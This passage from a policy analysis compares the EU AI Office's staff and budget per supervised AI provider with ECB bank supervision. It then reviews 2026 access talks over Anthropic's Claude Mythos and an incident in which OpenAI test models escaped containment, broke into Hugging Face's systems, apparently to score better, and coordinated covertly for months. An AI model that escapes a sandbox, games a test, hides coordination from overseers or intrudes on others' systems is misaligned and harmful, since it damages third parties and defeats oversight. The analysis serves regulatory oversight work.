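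Over the summer the Commission also advertised contract jobs in the two enforcement units, with a deadline of 8 September (European Commission, *Call CNECT RL AI/2026/FG III-IV*, 2026). In the text of the call, it estimated about 40 openings "over the year 2027" and invited technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals to apply (European Commission, 2026).

These are very probably the same posts as the 38, give or take a few. The numbers are close, the Commission planned to fill the 38 with contract staff and national experts on loan, and both sets of posts are for 2027. In a separate job notice, the European Commission (2026) sought an administrative assistant for the compliance unit who might help recruit "legal, technical, operational and administrative profiles" for enforcement under Article 75, the article that the amendment expanded. Those profiles nearly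 match the four in the call, which strengthens the link. The small surplus could cover people who leave.

The Commission has not said outright that the posts are the same. The call covers work on the AI Act as a whole, so the Commission could send some of the recruits to the AI Safety unit. Still, adding the two figures together and expecting 78 more people would be a mistake.

Probably none of the new staff had started by December 2026. The call places the jobs in 2027, and the money for the 38 depended on that year's budget. The financial statement included half a year's pay for the additional staff in 2026, so the Commission had originally hoped to have them at work by about the middle of that year. Instead, the AI Office began enforcement with the staff it already had.

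If all 40 new staff arrive and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 110 people and the whole office about 185. The number who would work on models depends on choices the Commission has not yet made. If it keeps to the reason it gave for the posts, most of the new staff would supervise chatbots and other systems, and the number of model supervisors would barely change.

### Who the experts are

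Virkkunen said that most of the AI Safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission does not publish the names of junior officials, so outsiders know only a few names. Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and RAND, a research organisation, was the unit's first staff member, according to Transformer. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Wout Schellaert, who tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 but has since left, tportal reported. At least two other members of the AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025.

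These are good recruits. Someone who has worked inside a developer knows which internal results exist and can ask for them by name, and someone who has run safety tests will notice when a model report leaves out conditions under which the model would have looked worse. But there are few of them for the work they have to do. The Commission concentrates on four main kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. If 25 to 30 people in the unit are technical and they divide evenly, each risk gets six or seven. Any leaning towards cybersecurity leaves fewer for the other three. A handful of biologists can read every provider's biological risk assessment, but they would struggle to repeat the tests behind one assessment while also reading the next.

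The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole AI Office, also ran the unit while the Code of Practice took shape and the first duties for model providers began to apply. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecommunications policy, roaming charges and technology funding. As tportal points out, he had no direct experience of AI safety. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because a head of unit in the Commission needs to get decisions through a large administration and can rely on specialists for the science. The year and a half without a permanent head probably did more harm, because candidates for a new team want to know who will lead it.

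The post of lead scientific adviser also took a long time to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty when Transformer reported on it in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford. His job, like the office's, covers innovation and the adoption of AI as well as the testing and evaluation of models.

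According to Uuk, the New York Times concluded in September that the AI Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement. This seems fair. The office has more expertise than most regulators could assemble in two years. It could probably find weak points in a developer's safety report, but it would have a harder time checking several developers' claims at once.

### How the Commission hires and what it pays

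The Commission usually recruits permanent officials through competitions that can take a year or more. For faster or more specialised hiring, it uses contract agents, who have fixed terms, and seconded national experts, whom member states lend for a few years. Of the 53 full-time equivalents for the new tasks in the financial statement, 43 are contract agents, five are seconded experts and only five are officials.

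The advertised jobs are for "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", though the work can include finding out whether a new model can help build a biological weapon. People in this category can normally stay at the Commission for no more than six years. Three of the four profiles in the 2026 call are in function group IV, the highest of the four groups for EU contract agents, which requires a university degree. The fourth profile, for paralegals, is in group III. Formally, even group IV staff work under the supervision of officials or temporary staff.

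Supervisors who have to leave after six years have had time to become very good at the work, and they take with them much of what the office has learned about a developer. Their most obvious next employer is another developer. In bank supervision, by contrast, the ECB replaced consultants with permanent posts. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told tportal's source that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

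Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the AI Office's job postings in 2025. EU staff pay little tax on these salaries, so they are worth more than the same salaries elsewhere in Brussels, and they compare well with academic pay. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, at least eight times the top of the office's range. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but do not compete with those in AI.

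The office cannot close that gap, but it may not need to. It has hired people from Google and leading universities anyway, presumably because some experts want to work on safety in the public interest or want influence over the rules. The Commission could hire faster, though. Its first call for AI technology specialists, advertised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, closed on 27 March 2024. Recruitment from the first calls was still under way that December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates took other jobs while they waited. If the 2026 call moves at the same pace, many of its recruits will not start before the summer of 2027.

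The Commission also requires its staff to be EU citizens, which excludes most of the British and American researchers who test frontier models, and it informally tries to keep a balance among the 27 member states. The pool of European AI specialists is "very small", according to Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface, and many of them prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. In a specialty such as biological risk, only a few dozen people in the world may have the right experience, and most of them may be ineligible.

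### Where the money comes from

The most often cited figure for the AI Office's budget is €46.5 million. Transformer took it from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with the UK institute's initial £100 million. Transformer did not say which years or costs the €46.5 million covers, so it may not be a yearly budget.

The Commission's own staffing rates give a better idea of the yearly cost. In the financial statement, 48 external staff cost €4.858 million a year and five officials cost €0.940 million. That comes to about €101,000 for a contract agent or seconded expert and €188,000 for an official. The AI Office employs both, and the mix is unclear, so the true cost lies somewhere between these two rates:

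| Group | Staff, July 2026 | If all were contract agents | If all were officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety unit | 38 | €3.8 million | €7.1 million |
| Both enforcement units | 72 | €7.3 million | €13.5 million |
| Whole AI Office | 145 | €14.7 million | €27.3 million |

The €46.5 million would therefore pay the whole office for about two to three years. It may have been start-up money for several years, or it may also cover research projects, computing and contracts. Either way, the staff who oversee the most capable models cost well under €10 million a year.

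The budget for the new tasks is also modest. The Commission put their total cost at €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027, including staff it already employs. For later years it gave €8.2 million, apparently per year. The 2027 sum is about a sixth of the supervisory fee that the very large banking group in the earlier example pays the ECB.

Almost all of the money for the additional staff comes from existing funds in Digital Europe, an EU programme for digital technology. For 2026, the Commission planned to take it from the programme's administrative budget, and for 2027 from the budget line for artificial intelligence, which otherwise supports the development and use of AI. Each new supervisor therefore leaves slightly less money for European AI projects. This makes it harder to ask for more supervisors, because the Commission is worried about falling behind the United States and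 China.

This funding is also unstable, because the European Parliament and the member states negotiate the EU budget every year, and the current seven-year framework, which includes Digital Europe, ends in 2027. Most of the posts the Commission advertised in 2026 will therefore have barely begun when their funding must be renegotiated.

Providers pay no supervisory fee under the AI Act. The standard form for the financial statement has a column for fee-funded posts, and the Commission left it empty. Banks, by contrast, cover the ECB's actual costs of supervision. If a model provider releases twice as many models or resists every request for information, supervising it costs the EU more, but the provider pays no more. The AI Office has to do the extra work with the same staff or wait for the next budget.

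### Outside testers and the Scientific Panel

The AI Office can do more testing than its own staff could do alone, because it also buys technical evaluations of systemic risks through public tenders. The Next Web reported that outside evaluators working for the office had trouble getting access to some frontier models in the first half of 2026. Buying this work makes sense because a specialist laboratory can keep a team of biologists or security researchers busy with several clients, while the AI Office may need them for only a few weeks per model. Contractors can also hire people of any nationality and pay them market salaries.

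Contractors do not solve the staffing problem, however, because the AI Office still has to decide which model to test and for what, obtain access, check the contractor's methods and defend the results if the provider disputes them. The ECB hires consultants too, but it has more than a thousand supervisory staff of its own to direct them. The budget for the AI Office's new tasks leaves little for buying expertise. Apart from staff and administration, it contains €500,000 in each of 2026 and 2027, which the Commission had already set aside for the office in the Digital Europe work programme.

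ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and that department has its own cybersecurity unit. Both strengthen cybersecurity, the area in which the AI Safety unit is already strongest.

The Scientific Panel has 60 members, more than the AI Safety unit's 38, but it first met only shortly before enforcement began. By November 2026 it had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. Its members serve alongside other work. If each gave two days a month, the panel would provide about 1,440 days a year, or six to seven full-time equivalents. That would be a welcome addition to the unit, especially if the members include experts the Commission could never hire. But the AI Office could hardly assign 60 part-time members with different specialities and schedules to follow one developer through the year. The panel will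 also spend some of its time advising national authorities.

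## Staff and money per supervised firm, calculated

About 40 people in the AI Office supervise the most capable AI models, while ECB Banking Supervision has well over a thousand staff for the euro area's largest banks. But the ECB has many more firms to supervise, so the fair comparison is per firm. That requires a count of supervised firms, which is easy to find for banks but hard for AI.

### How many firms there are

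The ECB directly supervised 112 banks at the start of 2026, and its *List of supervised banks* put the number at 110 in July. The ECB charged its 2025 fee to 113. The calculations here use 112, and using either of the other counts would change the results by less than 3%.

An average hides large differences between these banks. For the third quarter of 2025, the ECB (2025) counted 63 banks with assets under €100 billion, 41 larger ones and seven global systemically important banks, whose failure could disrupt finance worldwide.

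There should be an official count for AI as well. Under the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must also publish a list of such models, but it does not appear to have done so by late 2026. The article lets the Commission protect trade secrets, but the names of models already on sale can hardly be trade secrets.

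Without the list, the number has to be estimated from indirect evidence. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 21 companies have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Counting all the signatories would give too high a number, because most of the 21 are smaller companies that probably have no model above the threshold. Signing the safety chapter does not prove that a company has such a model, since the Commission's *General FAQ* allows companies without one to sign voluntarily.

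Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They come from 12 developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral AI, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. The newest models in the table date from mid-2025, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models are also above the threshold. Where a company discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the training computation from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations for Aramco's model from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. It rates this estimate as low-precision, so the model could easily be below the threshold. Aramco also may not offer the model in the EU.

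Five companies are in Epoch AI's table and have signed the safety chapter: Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft have signed and have the resources to train models as large as those in the table. Meta and Nvidia have not signed but have models in the table, which brings the total to nine. ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI would make it 12 if they sell in the EU, and Moonshot, also Chinese, would be the thirteenth. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly rivals the larger American models (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

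The number of relevant providers is therefore most likely between 10 and 15, with 20 as a cautious upper limit that allows for newcomers. The European Commission has said that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the code, which fits this range. If the seven likely signatories are most of them, there are at most 13 in all, although the Commission may not have counted Chinese companies that never notified it.

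The AI Office also deals with a much larger group of companies that make less capable models. In August 2026 it wrote to more than 30 of them about missing summaries of training data, according to Mondaq. These companies do not have the heavier duties, so dividing 40 people by that number would unfairly make the office look much weaker.

### Staff per firm

Forty people divided evenly among 10 providers is four per provider. With 15 providers it is 2.7, and with 20 it is two. If half of the compliance unit also works mainly on models, the total rises to about 55 people, which is 5.5, 3.7 and 2.8 per provider respectively.

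The average joint supervisory team has about 15 people, by the earlier estimate, and only four or five of them come from the ECB. The AI Office's staffing per firm compares quite well with those four or five. But its 40 people include the unit's managers and everyone who prepares or oversees tests, so a fair comparison must also count the inspectors, model specialists and horizontal units elsewhere in the ECB that a bank's team can call on.

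ECB Banking Supervision has an estimated 1,400 to 1,700 full-time equivalents, and 95.5% of its spending goes on significant institutions. If staff time divides the same way, each of these banks has an average of 12 to 15 ECB staff. Adding the estimated 1,300 to 2,100 full-time equivalents from national authorities raises that to between 24 and 33. With 15 AI providers, the average large bank has about five times as many supervisors as the average provider counting only ECB staff, and nine to 12 times as many counting national staff too. These multiples are rough because the bank headcounts are based on assumed salaries and inspection times.

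An even division of staff is unrealistic. The AI Office could give the leading developers bigger teams, as the ECB does for its largest banks. If it assigned 25 of its 40 people to five companies, each company would have a team of five, about as many as a small significant institution has. The remaining 15 would have to follow all the other providers, direct the outside testers and run the unit.

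### Money per firm

The ECB spent €659.0 million on significant institutions in 2025, or €5.9 million per bank. Excluding overhead, which is 38% of the ECB's supervisory spending, it spent about €3.6 million per bank.

At the Commission's own rates, 40 people in the AI Safety unit cost €4.0 million a year if all are contract agents and €7.5 million if all are officials. Outside evaluations add to this, and €3 million a year is a reasonable assumption, equal to the cost of 30 contract agents. The total is then €7.0 million to €10.5 million a year, or €0.5 million to €0.7 million for each of 15 providers.

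If the Commission supervises 15 providers, the ECB spends 8 to 13 times as much per firm as the Commission does when the ECB's overhead is included, and 5 to 8 times as much when it is excluded. The right multiple depends on how much overhead the Commission's staff rates cover, which is unclear.

The often cited €46.5 million budget would give a very different result of €3.1 million for each of 15 providers, but that budget probably covers several years or much more than supervising these models.

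### Adjusting for the size of the firm

A leading AI developer is much larger than the average bank, so a simple average may be the wrong comparison. One way to adjust for size is to apply the rate that large banks pay, 0.19% of their administrative expenses and depreciation. At that rate, an AI company with an assumed $20 billion of yearly costs would pay $38 million. That is about €33 million at an assumed $1.15 to the euro, at least three times the yearly cost of the AI Safety unit and its contracts for all providers together.

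This shows that a large AI company could easily afford to pay for supervision on the scale of a bank's, but not that the AI Office needs $38 million to supervise it. The ECB calculates its fees from banks' assets and risk. Those fees equal 0.19% of the banks' expenses, but the ECB never set that percentage as a target.

Costs also cover different things in the two industries. An AI developer spends heavily on computing, and if its bill for chips doubled, the calculation would double the supervision money without any new risk to examine. A bank's administrative expenses exclude the interest it pays depositors and its loan losses. One way to allow for this difference would be to count only a quarter of the AI company's costs. That would still give $9.5 million, or about €8.3 million, for supervision, which is more than the AI Safety unit's entire staff cost at the officials' rate.

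The gap nearly disappears for a small provider. A company with yearly costs of €500 million would owe €0.95 million at the banks' rate, not far above what the AI Office spends per provider. By this measure, the shortage of supervision is at the biggest developers.

### Model releases and the bank's yearly cycle

Banks usually change slowly enough that supervisors can build on the previous year's work. In the 2025 assessment, 6% of the banks the ECB supervises received a worse overall score than the year before, 19% received a better one, and the remaining three-quarters kept the same score.

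AI developers replace their main product several times a year. Three of the OpenAI models in Epoch AI's table, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3, came out in the first half of 2025. In 2026 OpenAI had at least two more, Luna and Sol, by the time enforcement began in August. An exact count is difficult because it is not always clear what makes a model new. AIAL considers both Luna and Sol to carry systemic risk and plans to treat such cases as separate models, even if one is built on the other. Epoch AI would count a model and its later versions only once.

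If a provider makes four major releases a year, 2.7 supervisors can spend about eight staff-months on each one. That time has to cover reading the model report, questioning the provider, arranging any tests and checking earlier promises. An average joint supervisory team has about 180 staff-months for one bank between yearly assessments. Successive models from one company often share safeguards and testing methods, so the supervisors can reuse some of their earlier work, although a jump in capability can make the old test results useless.

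| Per firm | 10 AI providers | 15 AI providers | 20 AI providers | Average large bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, if 40 people supervise models | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12 to 15 from the ECB, 24 to 33 with national staff |
| Staff, if 55 people supervise models | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | As above |
| Yearly cost with 40 staff (€ million) | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 5.9, or 3.6 without overhead |
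| Staff-months per major release (40 staff, four releases a year) or per yearly bank assessment | 12 | 8 | 6 | About 180 |

The number of models will probably grow much faster than the number of providers. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would be above it by the end of 2028. Today's 40 people would then each supervise between two and a half and eight models, though many of these will be old or out of use.

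Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so when Bertuzzi wrote. Raising it tenfold, to 10^26 operations, would help for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A higher threshold would also release some providers from the heavier duties, perhaps including some whose models deserve attention.

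### Why the real gap may be larger

The money comparison leaves out the national supervisors, whom the ECB does not pay. At an assumed €100,000 each, the 12 to 19 national staff per bank add between €1.2 million and €1.9 million, which brings the total to more than €7 million.

Bank supervisors also get more done per hour, because they start with figures in a common format and can compare one bank with a hundred others. The ECB spends almost €0.5 million per bank on supervisory statistics alone, roughly what the AI Office spends on all its work on one provider. An AI supervisor comparing two developers must first work out whether they ran the same test under the same conditions, and often they will not have.

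The average bank is also a lenient standard for companies like OpenAI and Google. If their failures could do as much harm as those of a global systemically important bank, the right comparison is the supervisory team for one of the largest banking groups, which probably has about 60 people. The AI Office could not fill one such team even if it assigned everyone who works on models to it.

### Why it may be smaller

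AI providers are few and make similar products, so a specialist in biological risk can use the same knowledge on every model, and a good set of test questions works for all of them with some adaptation. The ECB's teams cannot share work as easily, because the ECB has to understand consumer lenders, investment banks and small national banks in 21 countries with different languages and company laws.

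Software can also do part of the testing. Once the AI Office has a working set of tests, running it on another model takes mainly computing time. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). People still have to give each model suitable tools, check that its results reflect its full ability, and read the transcripts when a result looks odd. This work grows with the number of models, so the AI Office still needs evaluators even though automation lowers the cost of each test.

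The ECB has added large language models to Athena, its platform for analysing text, and uses AI assistants for data queries and document reviews. The AI Office could use similar tools to compare model reports, but they would not give it an advantage over the ECB.

The strongest reason to expect a smaller gap is that the ECB has tasks the AI Office does not, such as vetting bank directors. Off-site supervision and on-site inspections, the activities most similar to following and testing AI models, cost €362.5 million in 2025. That is about €3.2 million per large bank, or €2.0 million without overhead, assuming none of it went on smaller banks.

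Staff and money also measure only effort, not results. In 2025 the ECB developed a framework for evaluating whether its supervision works, and acknowledged that results may not show up in data, may take a long time to appear, or may have outside causes. A well-staffed team that never challenges its bank would score well in the table above, while five evaluators who find a dangerous flaw before a model's release could do more good than 50 people checking forms.

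### The case most favourable to the AI Office

If 55 people work on only 10 providers, the AI Office has 5.5 people per provider. It spends €1.3 million per provider if all 55 cost as much as officials and outside evaluations add €3 million in total. The ECB still spends €2.0 million per bank, even counting only its off-site and on-site work and excluding its overhead and the national supervisors. On the same basis, it has six to eight people per bank if its staff are divided among its activities in the same proportions as its spending.

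The AI Office is still slightly behind even on assumptions that favour it. The result for money is less certain than for staff, because the value of the evaluation contracts is assumed. If they cost about €10 million a year instead of €3 million, spending per firm would be equal. Leaving out the national supervisors also strongly favours the AI Office, since counting all of them would raise the bank's figure to at least 18 people.

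The AI Office has too few staff to give each provider a team as large as the average joint supervisory team in bank supervision. Ten teams of 15 would take 150 people, and the whole office had 145 in July 2026, about half of whom did not enforce the AI Act at all. It could, however, keep a standing team of four or five people for each leading developer. A team of that size can get to know a company well, read its reports closely and notice when a promised safeguard has not appeared. It cannot also repeat the important tests on every major release, so the AI Office would have to contract out most of that testing or test only a few releases.

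## Two tests before August 2026: access to Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion

Before its binding powers began, the AI Office saw only what AI companies agreed to show it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and five months passed before an EU agency could test it. In July, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a leading member of the European Parliament complained that he had learned of it from a company blog.

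A supervisor can miss things because it has no legal power to look or because the firm has no duty to report. Hiring more people fixes neither problem, so a shortage of staff may not be the only explanation for the Mythos and Hugging Face cases.

### Five months without Mythos

Anthropic said Claude Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave a preview only to selected organisations, mostly American, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The members of this scheme, called Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan and the security firm CrowdStrike, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The only known body outside the United States with access was the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested the model before its launch.

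The European Commission also wanted access to Claude Mythos. By May it had been trying for weeks without success, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office. Both companies were under the same law, so access depended on each company's willingness to give it.

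The European Parliament took up the matter in May. Thirty members from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Piotr Müller, a Polish member, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied with the AI Office's staff numbers and said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, Pisonero Hernández reported. Regnier also promised access "if needed" once the powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

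At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate. Anthropic then told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA advises on cybersecurity but does not enforce the AI Act.

The two sides spent the summer negotiating the terms of access. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. They also had to agree on how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used it. During the talks the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, another powerful Anthropic model. It later eased the restrictions but left foreign institutions' access to Mythos unsettled, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access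 to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). In late July, The Next Web was still reporting that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not have access to the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received. The configuration could change the results, because a model that refuses most hacking requests will look less dangerous than the same model without those safeguards. By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had been released about a week earlier.

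By October ENISA was also testing models from the French company Mistral to see how well they find, repair and exploit flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). ENISA does not appear to have published any results for Mythos. Its yearly assessment of EU cybersecurity rates the threat level as "substantial", but Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) notes that this rating does not yet take AI into account.

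The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access as part of an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. To be useful, the blueprint would have to settle in advance the questions that took up the summer of 2026: which body gets access, to which version, on whose computers, and which parts of the tests the developer may see. Otherwise the next restricted model could require the same negotiation, and the developer may well release a newer version before the negotiation ends.

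### Why access took so long

Until August, the main cause was that the Commission had no legal power to require access, so Anthropic could refuse its requests. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that the EU had to ask a private company's permission to examine a threat to its infrastructure. CEPS wanted the AI Office to be able to evaluate hacking capabilities itself rather than rely on developers' accounts.

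The AI Office could have ordered access under Article 92 from 2 August, but there is no public sign that it did. Regnier credited the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Next Web presented the handover as an early example of the AI Act working and attributed it to Article 55, but that article gives regulators no access to models. The prospect of an order may still have helped, since access came less than six weeks after the powers began. The Commission has not said whether pressure made a difference.

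An EU order might not have secured access while the White House restrictions were in force. If the EU orders a company to give it access to a model and the US government forbids the company to share that model abroad, the company has to disobey one of them. An American company would probably disobey the EU and risk a fine. Neither more staff nor stronger wording in the AI Act would solve this problem.

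The provider's duties were also weaker than they look, because they apply to models on the EU market and Anthropic had given the preview to a small, mostly American group. If that did not count as placing Mythos on the EU market, Anthropic did not yet have to give the AI Office a model report. It would still have had to notify the Commission that it was developing such a model, but a notification does not let anyone test it. A company that holds back a model because it is dangerous may therefore have fewer duties to the AI Office than a company that sells a less dangerous model to everyone.

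Staff probably mattered least for access, since nothing suggests that Anthropic refused because the AI Office was small. A larger office with a secure testing environment ready might have shortened the talks after June, but it could have done nothing about the White House. Staff matter more once testing begins, because someone has to turn the results into a decision about the provider. It is unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem.

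### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in a closed environment. The models escaped and broke into part of the systems that run Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to score better on the test. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they took no customer data.

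Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had coordinated on message boards for months without anyone noticing. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that technical details presented in August showed many copies of the models sharing what they had found, rather than one copy going astray.

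Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, said "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. They said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. (Anthropic had disclosed the day before that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.)

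Both accounts can be true, because Benifei was speaking as a member of parliament and incident reports under the AI Act go to the AI Office. The officials did not say how much notice they got. In OpenAI's case they presumably meant notice before its announcement of 21 July, since Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. The Commission may therefore have been told only a few days before everyone else. It also had to rely on OpenAI's own account for most of what it knew. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible.

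### Did the exemption for testing apply?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Küsters concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because it happened during an internal test.

The Commission takes a broader view. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, drawing on a Euronews report, says one Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Experts in the same article considered the Act inapplicable. The official's argument fits the Act's purpose better than its wording, because the exemption depends on what the developer was doing and at what stage, with no exception for tests that cause damage elsewhere. The rule on real-world testing helps the Commission only a little,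 since the models acted on real systems but OpenAI had not set up a test there.

A better argument for the Commission is that GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that it is a finished product available in Europe. The exemption covers testing before release, so it should not cover tests of a model that Europeans can already use. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing a model, which would make little sense if all their in-house work were exempt.

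However, this argument depends on whether the launch came before the test. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in early or mid-July, close to the time of the intrusion. If the test came first, the exemption may still have covered Sol then. OpenAI could also say that the version it tested was not the one on sale. Küsters is probably right about the other model if it was still unreleased. The Act most likely covered the incident because of Sol, but a company whose unreleased model did the same thing next year would have a good case for staying silent.

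### Was it a serious incident?

Even where the Act applies, Article 55 requires providers to report only "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines these as events that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and a breach of fundamental rights is hard to show without stolen customer data. That leaves property, and it is debatable whether the harm from a break-in that forces a company to clean up its production systems is serious. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

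The Code of Practice fits the case better. Its safety chapter, which OpenAI signed, covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks. The company has five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved. But the code cannot widen the Act's scope, so OpenAI could have argued that the testing exemption took precedence.

OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office. That does not settle the legal question, because a company can report as a precaution. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that, under the code, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

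OpenAI did not report at least two other episodes, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a discussion forum. In the other, in May 2026, they targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers who made the RubyGems case public said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and gathered public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Hennis writes that OpenAI did report the website episode, but Euractiv is more likely to be right because it was in direct contact with the Commission.

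Neither episode clearly meets the definition in Article 3(49), so OpenAI may have been within its rights. They look more like near misses, and Hennis found no mention of those in the AI Act. Under the code, providers are to consider near misses when they review their own risks and documents, but they don't have to report them when they happen.

### What more supervisors could have done in July

No realistic number of officials in Brussels would have caught the intrusion as it happened. The agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI itself had not noticed months of coordination in its own systems. Küsters doubts that reading the models' written reasoning would have helped much, because it is far easier to find a warning sign in one record than to raise an alarm across millions.

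More staff might have helped earlier in the year. Someone who followed OpenAI closely could have asked how the company isolates its most dangerous tests and who watches them at weekends. OpenAI had no duty to answer before August, but it was cooperating with the AI Office and might well have answered.

The gap in the provider's duties was probably more important. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, the AI Office could have had a warning from the RubyGems episode two months before the intrusion. But a company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and it is doubtful that OpenAI knew about this one in May, since outsiders brought it to light in September.

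The AI Office's lack of legal powers mattered mainly afterwards. Companies already had a reporting duty in July, but the Office could not yet fine them for ignoring it or compel them to answer follow-up questions. Officials said on 31 July that they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally". By October, the Commission was demanding information that the two companies had not volunteered.

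### What a bank supervisor would have had

A large bank in the euro area has to report a major computer incident much faster. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, it must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An interim report follows within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one within a month of the interim report. The national authority passes the reports on to the ECB. Whether an incident counts as major depends partly on numerical thresholds for factors such as clients affected, downtime and cost, which leave less room for argument than the word "serious" in the AI Act.

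These rules cover a bank's own systems and services, though. They would suit Hugging Face, the victim, better than OpenAI, which was more like a bank whose software had damaged another company. A bank in that position might not have to file such a report, and its joint supervisory team would matter more than the deadlines. The team would already know the bank's head of security and have the results of earlier inspections. It could ask for records the same day and request an inspection if the answers were poor.

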